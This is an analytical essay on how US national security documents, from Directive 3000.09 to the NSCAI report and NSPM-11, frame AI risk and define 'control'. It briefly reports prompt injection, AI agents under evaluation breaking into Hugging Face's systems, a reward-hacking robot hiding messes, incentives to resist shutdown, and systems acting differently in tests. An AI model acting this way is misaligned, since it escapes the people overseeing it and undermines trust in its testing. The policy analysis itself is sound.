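# How national security commissions and strategy documents frame AI risk

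## What these documents are, and what "control" means in them

In 2012, the US Department of Defense issued its first rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Commissions, presidents, intelligence agencies, defence ministries and alliances have since published many more documents on AI and national security. These documents mostly treat AI as a tool that states and people use, so the danger depends on who holds it. Some also raise the worry that people might lose the ability to control the AI itself.

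It is hard to tell how seriously a government takes that worry, because the documents differ greatly in legal force, some of the relevant text is secret, and officials use the word "control" for at least five different things.

### What force each kind of document has

An advisory commission cannot issue orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) lists five features of American ones: Congress creates the commission, it exists for a limited time, its role is advisory, members of Congress appoint some or all of its members, and it reports to Congress. Commissions that study a policy problem usually end by recommending new laws or executive action, the report notes, and the recommendations take effect only if Congress or the president adopts them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which worked from 2018 to 2021, was a commission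 of this type.

A presidential memorandum is an order. In 2000 the Justice Department advised the White House, in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever its title, and stays in force until a later president acts, even after its signer leaves office. Its authority must come from the Constitution or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Biden Administration's Initial Presidential Directives in Context*. A directive binds federal officials. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, ends with a standard clause under which nobody outside the government gains a right to enforce it in court. If an agency ignores an instruction, it is up to the president to notice and act.

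Such orders can also be short-lived. NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, less than twenty months after he signed it. A binding order with a deadline can still go unfulfilled. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) gives the example of Barack Obama's January 2009 order to close the Guantánamo Bay detention facility within one year. The facility was still open when he left office eight years later.

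A national security strategy sets out the president's goals but seldom gives an agency head a task with a due date. The president signs it and sends it to Congress. The Army War College's page *National Security Strategy (NSS)* describes the strategy's purpose as giving "a broad strategic context" for using military power alongside the country's other instruments. Defence strategies do much the same for a single ministry. NATO's strategies are agreements among member governments, which then have to carry them out at home.

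A department directive is narrower and more binding. The most relevant one here is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapon systems, which everyone in the department has to follow. A president can order changes to such a directive. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an updated version.

The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment is a judgement about the world and contains no instructions. The Director of National Intelligence must submit it to four congressional committees every year under *50 U.S.C. § 3043b*, as reproduced by CounselStack. A study that a department pays an outside firm to write has even less official standing. The contract is evidence that someone in government wanted the question answered, but not that anyone there agreed with the answer.

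Secrecy complicates all of this, and the rules vary by document. The threat assessment must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. For the national security strategy, the president submits a classified report and may add an unclassified summary, under the statute FindLaw prints as *Annual national security strategy report*. Many presidential directives on national security stay secret for years or decades. NSPM-11 is public, but Trump ordered a classified annex to it within 90 days. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI models but decided not to release the framework itself.

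A public document can understate a government's concerns. This seems especially likely when the concerns are about the government's own AI systems, since officials have reason not to reveal weaknesses. Silence on a subject in a public document is therefore weak evidence that officials are unconcerned, while a public order is much better evidence that they are concerned, because somebody had to agree to it.

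### Entman's four questions

The standard account of framing comes from *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame a situation, Entman argued, is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, who deserves moral praise or blame, and the remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Journalists who used it presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' aggression as atheistic, and commended US support for the other side.

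Four good questions to ask of any government document are what the problem is, what causes it, who is in the right or the wrong, and what should be done. A given text may address only some of them, and one sentence may address several at once.

What a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", only 22 percent did. Both descriptions were true, but each drew attention away from half of the facts. Omission can also narrow the range of remedies people consider. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news presented two options,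 war soon or sanctions now and probably war later. It rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people argued for it.

How a document defines the problem with AI tends to shape what it treats as the cause, whom it blames and what remedy it proposes. If the problem is that a rival state may field better AI, the rival is both the cause and the party at fault, and the natural remedy is to build faster. If the problem is that a very capable system might escape everyone's control, part of the cause is how a country's own engineers train and release such systems, blame is harder to assign, and building faster starts to look like part of the problem. A government can sincerely hold both worries, but because the remedies conflict, it matters a lot which worry it backs with money and orders.

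Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced readers. The four questions help identify what officials chose to put forward, but not who was persuaded.

### Five meanings of "control"

Almost any defence minister would sign a statement that "our forces must never lose control of the AI systems on which they rely." This invented example has at least five meanings, which call for different remedies.

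On the most ordinary reading, the minister means *operator control*, the ability of a commander or user to direct, stop or overrule a system in use. The fear is that a drone will keep attacking after its operator has called it off. The White House defines "controllability" similarly in NSPM-11, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The remedies are good interfaces, testing, training and a clear chain of command.

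The minister might also mean *capture by an adversary*, in which an enemy or thief steals, hacks or takes over the system. The AI may work perfectly, but for the wrong people. One form of this is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database and an AI agent reads and follows them. Another is theft of the model, or of its abilities through "distillation", which means training a copy on the original's answers. The remedy is security, and Trump's memorandum gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies against such threats.

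*Supplier control* is a company's ability to limit, alter or switch off a system that the government depends on. A vendor that rents AI to an army, for example, may disagree with the army about how to use it. NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that neither suppliers nor adversaries can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which US personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Someone worried about runaway AI might want the developer to keep an off switch, so reducing supplier control could make that risk worse.

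In *unintended escalation*, automated systems cause a crisis or war to grow beyond what leaders on either side intended. For example, two air defence networks might react to each other's reactions within seconds. Both may work exactly as designed, but leaders have lost control of the crisis. The remedies are hotlines, delays and agreements with the other side, which none of the earlier fixes provide.

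The last meaning is *loss of control* in the sense that AI safety researchers use. The best reference for it is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey of the evidence published by Britain's science department. The report defines loss of control scenarios as ones where one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Such scenarios require systems that can undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and are in a setting that gives them the chance.

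The word "anyone's" excludes cases where some person still has control. If a thief takes an AI system, the thief controls it. If a vendor switches it off, the vendor does. When one operator's stop button fails, a superior or an engineer can usually still shut the system down, and in a runaway crisis each side may still command its own machines. In a loss of control, no human is in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what "control" consists of, points out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without the AI gaining it.

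The condition about regaining control separates the scenario from everyday malfunctions, which Bengio and colleagues treat under reliability. It also makes their definition stricter than some others. The previous edition of their survey, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The same paper quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, refers in its definition to a "human operator" who can no longer constrain the system or return it to a safe state, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports. Read literally, that could cover a single crew losing control of a single drone, which is why operator control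 and loss of control are so easily confused.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the definition of loss of control matters. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. By that definition, one could argue that the agents were out of control for a while. By the stricter definition they were not, because people stopped them and the harm was bearable. The Panel concludes that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment came together in a real system, and that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems. That seems right even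 under the stricter definition.

Experts disagree sharply about how likely the strict kind of loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. The same researchers distinguish a "passive" loss of control, in which society hands so many decisions to AI that people gradually lose control even though no system resists them. Officials sometimes mean this gradual version, and in those cases it should have its own name.

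### How much weight a mention carries

Once it is clear that a document concerns loss of control in the strict sense, the next thing to settle is how much its authors committed to. There are four levels:

1. Loss of control is absent.
2. The authors name it in passing, often in a list of other risks.
3. They define it, or describe it closely enough that a reader could tell whether it had happened.
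4. They tie it to an order that names an agency and sets a deadline.

The jump to the last level is the largest, because an outsider can then check whether the thing got done. NSPM-11 illustrates the difference, though its examples concern operator control, not loss of control, a phrase that does not appear in its public text. The instruction to rewrite Directive 3000.09 names one official and sets a 90-day deadline. The instruction to prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable is addressed to "agencies" in general and has no date.

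Applying the scale takes some judgement. A commission cannot issue orders, so it is fairer to judge it by whether its recommendations name who should act and by when. A threat assessment can reach the third level at most, but a clear definition in one may show more serious thought than a vague order in another document. Even the top level measures only commitment on paper, as Guantánamo shows.

Entman warned that coders who simply count terms treat every mention as equally important and miss how the important ones fit together. Counting each document's uses of "control" would be quicker, but it would have this problem. A single obscure mention can strike readers strongly if it matches what they already believe, and they can miss a theme that fills a text if it doesn't.

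Counting uses of the word "control" can be badly misleading, as NSPM-11 shows. The public text of the White House memorandum contains the word or its derivatives four times: once in a demand that AI be "controllable", once in the instruction on research, and twice in definitions. None of the four refers to loss of control. The memorandum's most forceful sentence about who may control military AI, which bars companies and adversaries from disabling or altering it, does not contain the word.

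## 2012 to 2020: weapons directives, ethical principles and the first AI strategies

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued its first public rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). No other country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons at that point, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive also covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a target a person has picked, but not unarmed drones, mines or systems for cyber operations.

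The central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department did not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A ship's captain who turns on automatic missile defences for an hour makes one judgment that may cover dozens of interceptions, which can satisfy the directive. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the phrase was still ambiguous a decade later. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that American diplomats have built much of their position at the UN around the phrase.

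Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials (two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff), once before formal development and again before fielding. Three kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they do not select people as targets
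- non-lethal measures against equipment, such as some electronic attacks

In an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive everything in the review except the legal check.

It is hard to know how much this process has constrained anyone. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review as of 2019. The review may have deterred people from proposing weapons that would need it, they may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, or any reviews may have been secret.

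The policy paragraphs of the 2012 directive refer to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning capture by an adversary. The more detailed enclosures mostly shorten this to "loss of control of the system", which someone reading only those pages could take to mean a weapon that nobody controls. The shorter phrase probably means the same as the full one, because the enclosure on testing refers back to the longer sentence, and the remedies that accompany the phrase include anti-tamper mechanisms and information security, which keep intruders out.

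The directive's other main concern is the "unintended engagement", in which a weapon hits people or things that its operators did not mean to target. The department listed failures that could cause one, including human error, bad code, lost communications, jamming, enemy hacking and unexpected battlefield situations. The list is open-ended, and testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". But nothing on the list resembles a weapon that competently pursues something its operators don't want, which seems a reasonable omission for the weapons of 2012.

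The Department of Defense replaced the directive in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new version is longer, at 24 pages to the original's 15 by Breaking Defense's count, but the core is the same, including the phrase about human judgment. An official quoted in the department's own news story called it "a clarification, not a major change". The new version replaces the words "loss of control" with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which removes the old ambiguity.

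Scharre compared the changes line by line and found that some rules became tighter and others looser. Commanders' intentions now limit where a weapon may operate as well as for how long, and a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Testers must show that engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour. Among the looser rules, the department used to require that its safeguards "ensure" proper functioning and now asks for "sufficient confidence". One senior official can now request a waiver, which previously required all three. A supervised weapon may also defend a base with nobody stationed beside it, so there may be no one there to shut it down by hand. President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026.

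### The White House considers superintelligence

In October 2016, the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report described an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people. The dystopian version is loss of control in the strict sense, because people can neither understand nor control these machines and end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

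The council's verdict was that long-term worries about such machines "should have little impact on current policy". It gave two main reasons:

1. AGI, artificial general intelligence that would match people across the full range of mental tasks, was a long way off. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would build it for at least decades. The cover letter called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years.
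2. The right near-term policies were almost identical whether or not the fears were justified. By working on the safety, security and privacy problems of existing AI, and funding some long-term research, the government would also build the capacity to handle the bigger risks.

The second reason is a good one, but it depends heavily on the first. If AGI is thirty years away, trained engineers, better testing and more research are worth having whether or not the fears are justified. If it is five years away, the right policies differ in the two cases. A government that believed the fears might want to stop companies from training certain systems, and one that didn't would never accept the cost. Ten of the council's twenty years have now passed, and its forecast looks much less reliable than it did.

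The council did hedge. It recommended that one of its own subcommittees watch for milestones on the way to AGI and report regularly to senior officials, which names who should act but sets no date. Obama's own view was similar. In an interview excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), he said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, and he expected later generations to see AGI coming and work out what to do. (MIRI is a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI.)

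Others had given the White House conflicting advice on how much to worry about AI. MIRI's selection of public comments includes one from a US Chamber of Commerce centre, which wrote that AI works within whatever limits people set, and one from AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, which reported that most of them doubted the prospect of superintelligence. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to the council's paper likening AI's promise to the effect of mobile computing. He suggested that the origin of life was a closer comparison, and suspected that officials had toned the paper down to avoid alarming the public.

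On weapons, the National Science and Technology Council mostly restated Directive 3000.09, which it said neither prohibits nor encourages autonomous weapons. It also complained that "meaningful human control", the phrase some other governments preferred, was undefined. The directive's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was also undefined.

### Competition moves to the front

Fourteen months later the Trump administration published the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2017). Its chapter on prosperity has two sentences on AI and lists it with encryption, gene editing and nanotechnology among the technologies to prioritise "to maintain our competitive advantage". On that basis, C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018) reported that AI had officially become a national priority.

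The text around these two sentences matters more than they do. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 National Security Strategy* summarises the administration's view that great-power rivalry had again become a central feature of international security. The White House called China and Russia "revisionist powers" and accused China of stealing American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It told agencies to adopt an approach that "rewards rapid fielding and risk taking". On Entman's questions, the problem is a shrinking lead, rivals caused it and are to blame, and the remedy is speed. In 2016 the council had seen the main difficulty as the unpredictable behaviour of AI systems outside the laboratory, and its remedy was better engineering.

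The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy followed in January 2018. Passages in Inside Privacy's *Defense Department Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a law firm's commentary, show that it had the same emphasis. It described the return of "long-term strategic competition" and listed AI among the technologies that would help the United States win future wars.

The Pentagon approved its first AI strategy, which was classified, in June 2018 and released a public summary in February 2019, as FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported. In the summary, the Department of Defense wrote that Chinese and Russian spending on military AI threatened to erode American advantages and "destabilize the free and open international order". Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) described this as an "existential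 threat" to that order, which is somewhat stronger than the department's wording. The department also listed obsolete weapons, weaker alliances, lost markets and a lower standard of living as consequences of moving too slowly, but it did not include a similar list for moving too fast.

The Department of Defense acknowledged some of AI's risks, so the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* goes a bit far in describing the department's tone as "solely positive". The department conceded that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error". It promised research on AI with fewer accidents and less unexpected behaviour, and on the "emergent effects" that arise when two or more systems interact. It also wanted open international research on safety to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents" that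 could lead to unintended escalation. It committed to "near- and long-term AI safety", but did not explain what the long-term part involved or mention loss of control.

### The five principles, and how far governability reaches

The department had promised ethical principles in that strategy, and the Secretary of Defense adopted five in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. They apply to all the department's AI, not only to weapons, and the Department of Defense later wrote them into the 2023 directive:

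- Responsible: staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
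- Governable: the department designs AI to do its intended job while keeping the ability "to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

Governability, which NATO later adopted too, is the principle closest to the subject of loss of control. Reliability is about getting a system to work, and governability is about being able to stop it if it doesn't. This requires that the problem be noticed and that someone then be able to stop the system. The wording leaves open whether a person or monitoring software has to notice the problem.

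This is a sensible rule for much of the AI the Pentagon was planning to use. The 2018 strategy, for example, described software that predicts when F-16 parts will need maintenance. If it starts flagging healthy engines as faulty, mechanics will notice and someone will turn it off.

Faults are harder to notice when they make a system look better. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council reprinted an example from the research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A cleaning robot that earns a reward for a room free of messes might cover the messes up, switch off its own vision so that it finds none, or hide from people who would point out new ones. The owner sees no messes and hears no complaints, and so has no reason to use the off switch, even though it works.

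People may also notice a problem too late. In its comment to the White House, reproduced by MIRI, AAAI warned that AI systems can make decisions faster, and on a much broader scale, than people can monitor, and suggested that the government consider limiting their speed in some settings. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by requiring a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the limits its commander intended to break off or go back to an operator for instructions. This is stronger than governability in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a person noticing the problem, though the weapon's software must still detect that it has reached the limit.

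Someone must then be able to switch the weapon off. Supervised weapons can now operate with nobody beside them, so the operator may depend on a communications link, which an enemy can jam. A commander may also have good reasons to leave the weapon on. During a massed missile attack, a defence system that sometimes picks the wrong target may be better than none.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the problem of AI systems interfering with their own shutdown in a 2016 comment to the White House, one of several that MIRI collected. An algorithm that tries to maximise its future reward can have an incentive to resist interruption, since it may receive less reward if someone stops it. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, warned in the same round of comments that powerful systems might find "clever" ways around the constraints people put on them.

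Taken literally, governability rules such a system out, because the department may not field AI that it cannot deactivate. But the Pentagon assumed that engineers could tell before deployment whether a system had this problem, and the principle includes no test for it. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to undergo trials in realistic conditions. These trials are good evidence about a weapon that behaves the same way in a trial as in a war, but they would be much weaker evidence about a system capable enough to tell the two apart.

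The principle is narrower still because it covers only "deployed" systems, and a system can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still under evaluation at OpenAI. The Pentagon memorandum also covers only the Pentagon's own AI, so it does not bind a private laboratory.

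## 2018 to 2021: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

### A commission to advance AI

Before the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles, Congress had created a body with a much wider brief, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, its task was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI and related technologies to meet the country's security needs.

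The law also lists topics for the commission to examine. The commission's summary of that list has nine items, and the first five are national competitiveness, ways to sustain a technological advantage, international trends, research funding and the workforce. The risks of military use are sixth and ethics is seventh. The last item, the future evolution of AI, gave the commission the most room to discuss loss of control.

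Congress had therefore settled the direction in advance and had not asked the commission whether the country should slow down. In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari described the mission from Congress as "to maintain the United States' advantage in artificial intelligence". So the commission's recommendation to go faster is weak evidence that doing so was wise. What it wrote about risk is more informative, because the law did less to shape it.

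The commission had fifteen members. Members of Congress nominated twelve of them, and the secretaries of defence and commerce nominated the other three, according to NSCAI's published list. The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who then ran his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense.

Four members worked for companies that sell computing services to the government: Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Andrew Moore of Google. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a partner at the investment firm Alsop Louie. Five came from research institutions: Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Ken Ford of the Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition, José-Marie Griffiths of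 Dakota State University, William Mark of SRI International and Jason Matheny of Georgetown University. The other two were Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator with her own consultancy, and Katharina McFarland, a former Pentagon official who chaired a National Academies board on army research.

These people knew a great deal about how organisations build and buy AI. Some of their employers also stood to sell much of what the commission would recommend buying.

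Before its final report, the commission published an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two quarterly memoranda and several papers on COVID-19. The 2019 *Interim Report* followed more than 200 briefings and set out 27 initial judgments. The 2020 *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* had separate parts on research, national security uses of AI, talent and protecting American technology, and a last part on both ethics and global cooperation. Congress wrote some of the commission's proposals into law before the final report appeared.

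The commissioners also held five public sessions and posted more than 700 pages of drafts. They described this as a commitment to transparency, but it wasn't entirely voluntary. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had sued for access, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the open-meetings law for advisory committees applied to the commission.

### The final report's frame

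The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The copy in The Black Vault's *Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has 756 pages, including draft laws and step-by-step plans for agencies. The report's sixteen chapters are divided equally between "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition".

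The commission defined the problem, in Entman's sense, unusually directly. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". In its *Executive Summary*, the NSCAI presented AI as a world-altering technology with both civilian and military uses. It warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade.

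The commission gave two causes: China's plans, resources and progress, and the US government's own weak technical infrastructure, slow adoption and, above all, shortage of people who understood the technology. Schmidt and Work called that shortage "the single greatest inhibitor" to the government's use of AI. The 2017 National Security Strategy had put much more of the blame on foreign theft.

Schmidt and Work called the AI competition "a values competition" and described China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a "chilling precedent". NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) acknowledged that over half of the world's advanced democracies also used AI surveillance systems, and that such systems could help erode the rule of law in states already moving away from it.

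The commission's proposed remedies included $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion to bring advanced chip manufacturing back to the United States, a new academy to train technical civil servants, and a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. It also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) quotes a speaker at the final meeting who didn't think this was the time for "incremental toggles to federal research budgets".

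The commission framed AI as a tool almost throughout. Schmidt and Work called it the "most powerful tool in generations for benefiting humanity", then listed the states, criminals and terrorists who would misuse it. In the draft's opening chapter, the commission introduced five threats that adversaries had developed or soon would develop and use against the United States. Each involves somebody with bad intentions. The list is reasonable, but a writer who starts by asking what enemies will do with AI will miss cases in which no human is in charge.

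The commissioners did warn against haste, borrowing the basketball coach John Wooden's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". They worried mainly that a failure might make operators and the public lose confidence in AI, so even their argument for caution was partly about getting AI adopted. They thought delay was more dangerous, since the next generation might have to use obsolete tools to fight a modern adversary.

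### Chapter 4: autonomous weapons and escalation

The commission gave autonomous weapons a chapter of their own. Defense One (2021) predicted that its judgments on them would be the most controversial part of the whole report. There are four, in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*:

1. Militaries can use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons lawfully, so long as a human commander or operator authorises their use.
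2. The Pentagon's existing procedures are capable of ensuring that American autonomous weapons are safe, reliable and lawful.
3. There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

On the lawfulness of autonomous weapons, the commission's main point was that a commander can be accountable for an attack without approving every step, much as Directive 3000.09 allows. How often a human should have to renew approval depends on the setting. A weapon that loiters over a city for a long time needs more frequent approval than one operating underwater, where there are fewer civilians and conditions are more predictable. The commission thought that requiring approval at every step might cause more deaths, because commanders would use unguided weapons instead.

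The commission also hoped that AI would help soldiers identify targets. A study of the war in Afghanistan, cited in a footnote, found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which US forces killed or injured civilians. That is a strong argument for better target recognition but a weaker one for autonomy, since software can point out a likely mistake and leave the decision to a human.

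The judgment about the Pentagon's procedures is the least convincing. It relies heavily on Directive 3000.09, but as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the directive's senior review process. It is also hard to reconcile with the commission's own chapter on testing, which calls for "an entirely new type" of testing and evaluation because the methods for older systems can't provide the necessary assurance. The commissioners may have meant that the department had the right institutions and would develop the right tests. That prediction would be defensible, but it differs from saying that existing procedures are good enough.

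The third judgment rests partly on the fact that Russia and China have published nothing like Directive 3000.09. The commission wrote that their processes "are secret, if they exist at all". It also had some other evidence. Russia had used poorly performing ground robots in Syria, and a Chinese company was advertising an armed drone for export as capable of autonomous, lethal strikes.

#### How a war could start by accident

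The commission's main worry about autonomous weapons was unintended escalation. It warned that if battles come to depend on whose AI performs better, states could feel pressure to field systems before testing them properly and to choose designs that react faster. Faster systems would leave people less time to intervene, or to de-escalate when something goes wrong.

The commission identified three risks: a system may fail to work as intended, systems that work well separately may interact in untested ways, and machines or people may misread a signal.

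For example, a faulty sensor could make one navy's drone swerve towards another navy's ship while both navies are patrolling the same strait. The ship's automatic defences would shoot the drone down. The first navy's network, which has never encountered those defences, could classify the loss as the start of a battle and launch more drones. A few seconds later, the navies would be at war without either admiral having chosen it.

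Testing one's own weapons can't fully prevent this, because nobody can test them against the enemy's secret software. The commission recognised this limit and recommended raising AI in the existing Strategic Security Dialogue with Russia and starting an equivalent with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. The talks might in time lead to an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement that set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships. The three countries could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would block automatic escalation in certain scenarios unless a human intervened.

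#### Nuclear decisions

The commission wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to include this in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and then to press Russia and China for the same commitment. Under its proposal, AI could still help with early warning. The commission cited reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate nuclear launches, and that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to promise that China would make the pledge. President Xi made the commitment alongside President Biden in 2024.

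Nobody could verify such promises, but the commission thought they would help anyway. It called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which countries have less reason to automate their launch systems if they are confident that others aren't doing so. Game theorists call that a stag hunt, because each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. A mere promise can help in a stag hunt, because each side then knows what to expect. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unverifiable promise is nearly worthless, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

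The commission noted as an exception that a leader may want an automatic launch system because he trusts machines more than his own officers to carry out the order. Reassurance about the other side does not address that distrust.

#### Why not a ban?

The difference between the two games also helps explain why the commission accepted an unverifiable nuclear pledge but rejected an unverifiable ban on autonomous weapons. It expected that a state would gain an advantage by secretly keeping autonomous weapons, so states would be tempted to cheat.

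The commission had other objections to a ban on autonomous weapons. After years of discussion at the UN, states still hadn't agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. To check compliance, foreign inspectors would need access to the weapons' code at short notice, which the commission thought no military would allow. It said Russia and China would probably make empty commitments, so the pressure would fall on countries that keep their word. And if some allies signed and the United States didn't, their forces might find it harder to fight together.

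The verification problem seems the most serious. Two weapons can look identical from outside and differ only in whether the software waits for a person's approval, and an update can change that overnight. The definition problem is less serious, since states could start with a narrow category, such as weapons that select people as targets without human approval. The commission accepted that countries might one day regulate particular types of AI weapons. It also supported research on how to verify limits on them, for instance through tamper-evident records that inspectors could spot-check.

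The phrase "loss of control" appears in the chapter in a passage on keeping autonomous weapons away from unauthorised users. The commission proposed features that would stop such people from using or reprogramming a weapon, and suggested sharing these with Russia and China to prevent "the proliferation or loss of control" of certain systems. As a precedent, it cited an American technology for preventing the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons, which the United States had shared with the Soviet Union. The phrase here means capture by an adversary, as it did in the 2012 directive.

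### Justified confidence

The commission discusses safety most generally in chapter 7, which it summarised in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. The term "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". People need such grounds before they depend on a system, and they need stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

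The idea is useful because people can trust a system too much or too little. A pilot may attack the wrong building because she trusted a poor target-recognition system or because she ignored a warning from an excellent one. The aim is to match trust to the evidence. The commission put this as a question for whoever is about to use a system: "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" The answer depends on the circumstances, since users can tolerate fairly frequent errors from software that sorts maintenance records but not from software that warns of a missile attack.

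The commission went through five areas and made recommendations in each:

- **Reliability:** AI is often brittle at the edge of its competence, and it is hard to predict where that edge is. The government should fund research on robustness, security and interpretability (understanding why a system does what it does), and design systems to contain the damage when a part fails.
- **Working with people:** users both over-trust and under-trust machines, so agencies should clarify who does what and train their staff.
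- **Testing:** the Pentagon should test systems continuously, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should supply metrics and tools.
- **Leadership:** each important agency and military service should have a full-time senior official for responsible AI.
- **Accountability:** agencies should monitor and audit systems in use, review the riskiest ones and let staff raise concerns.

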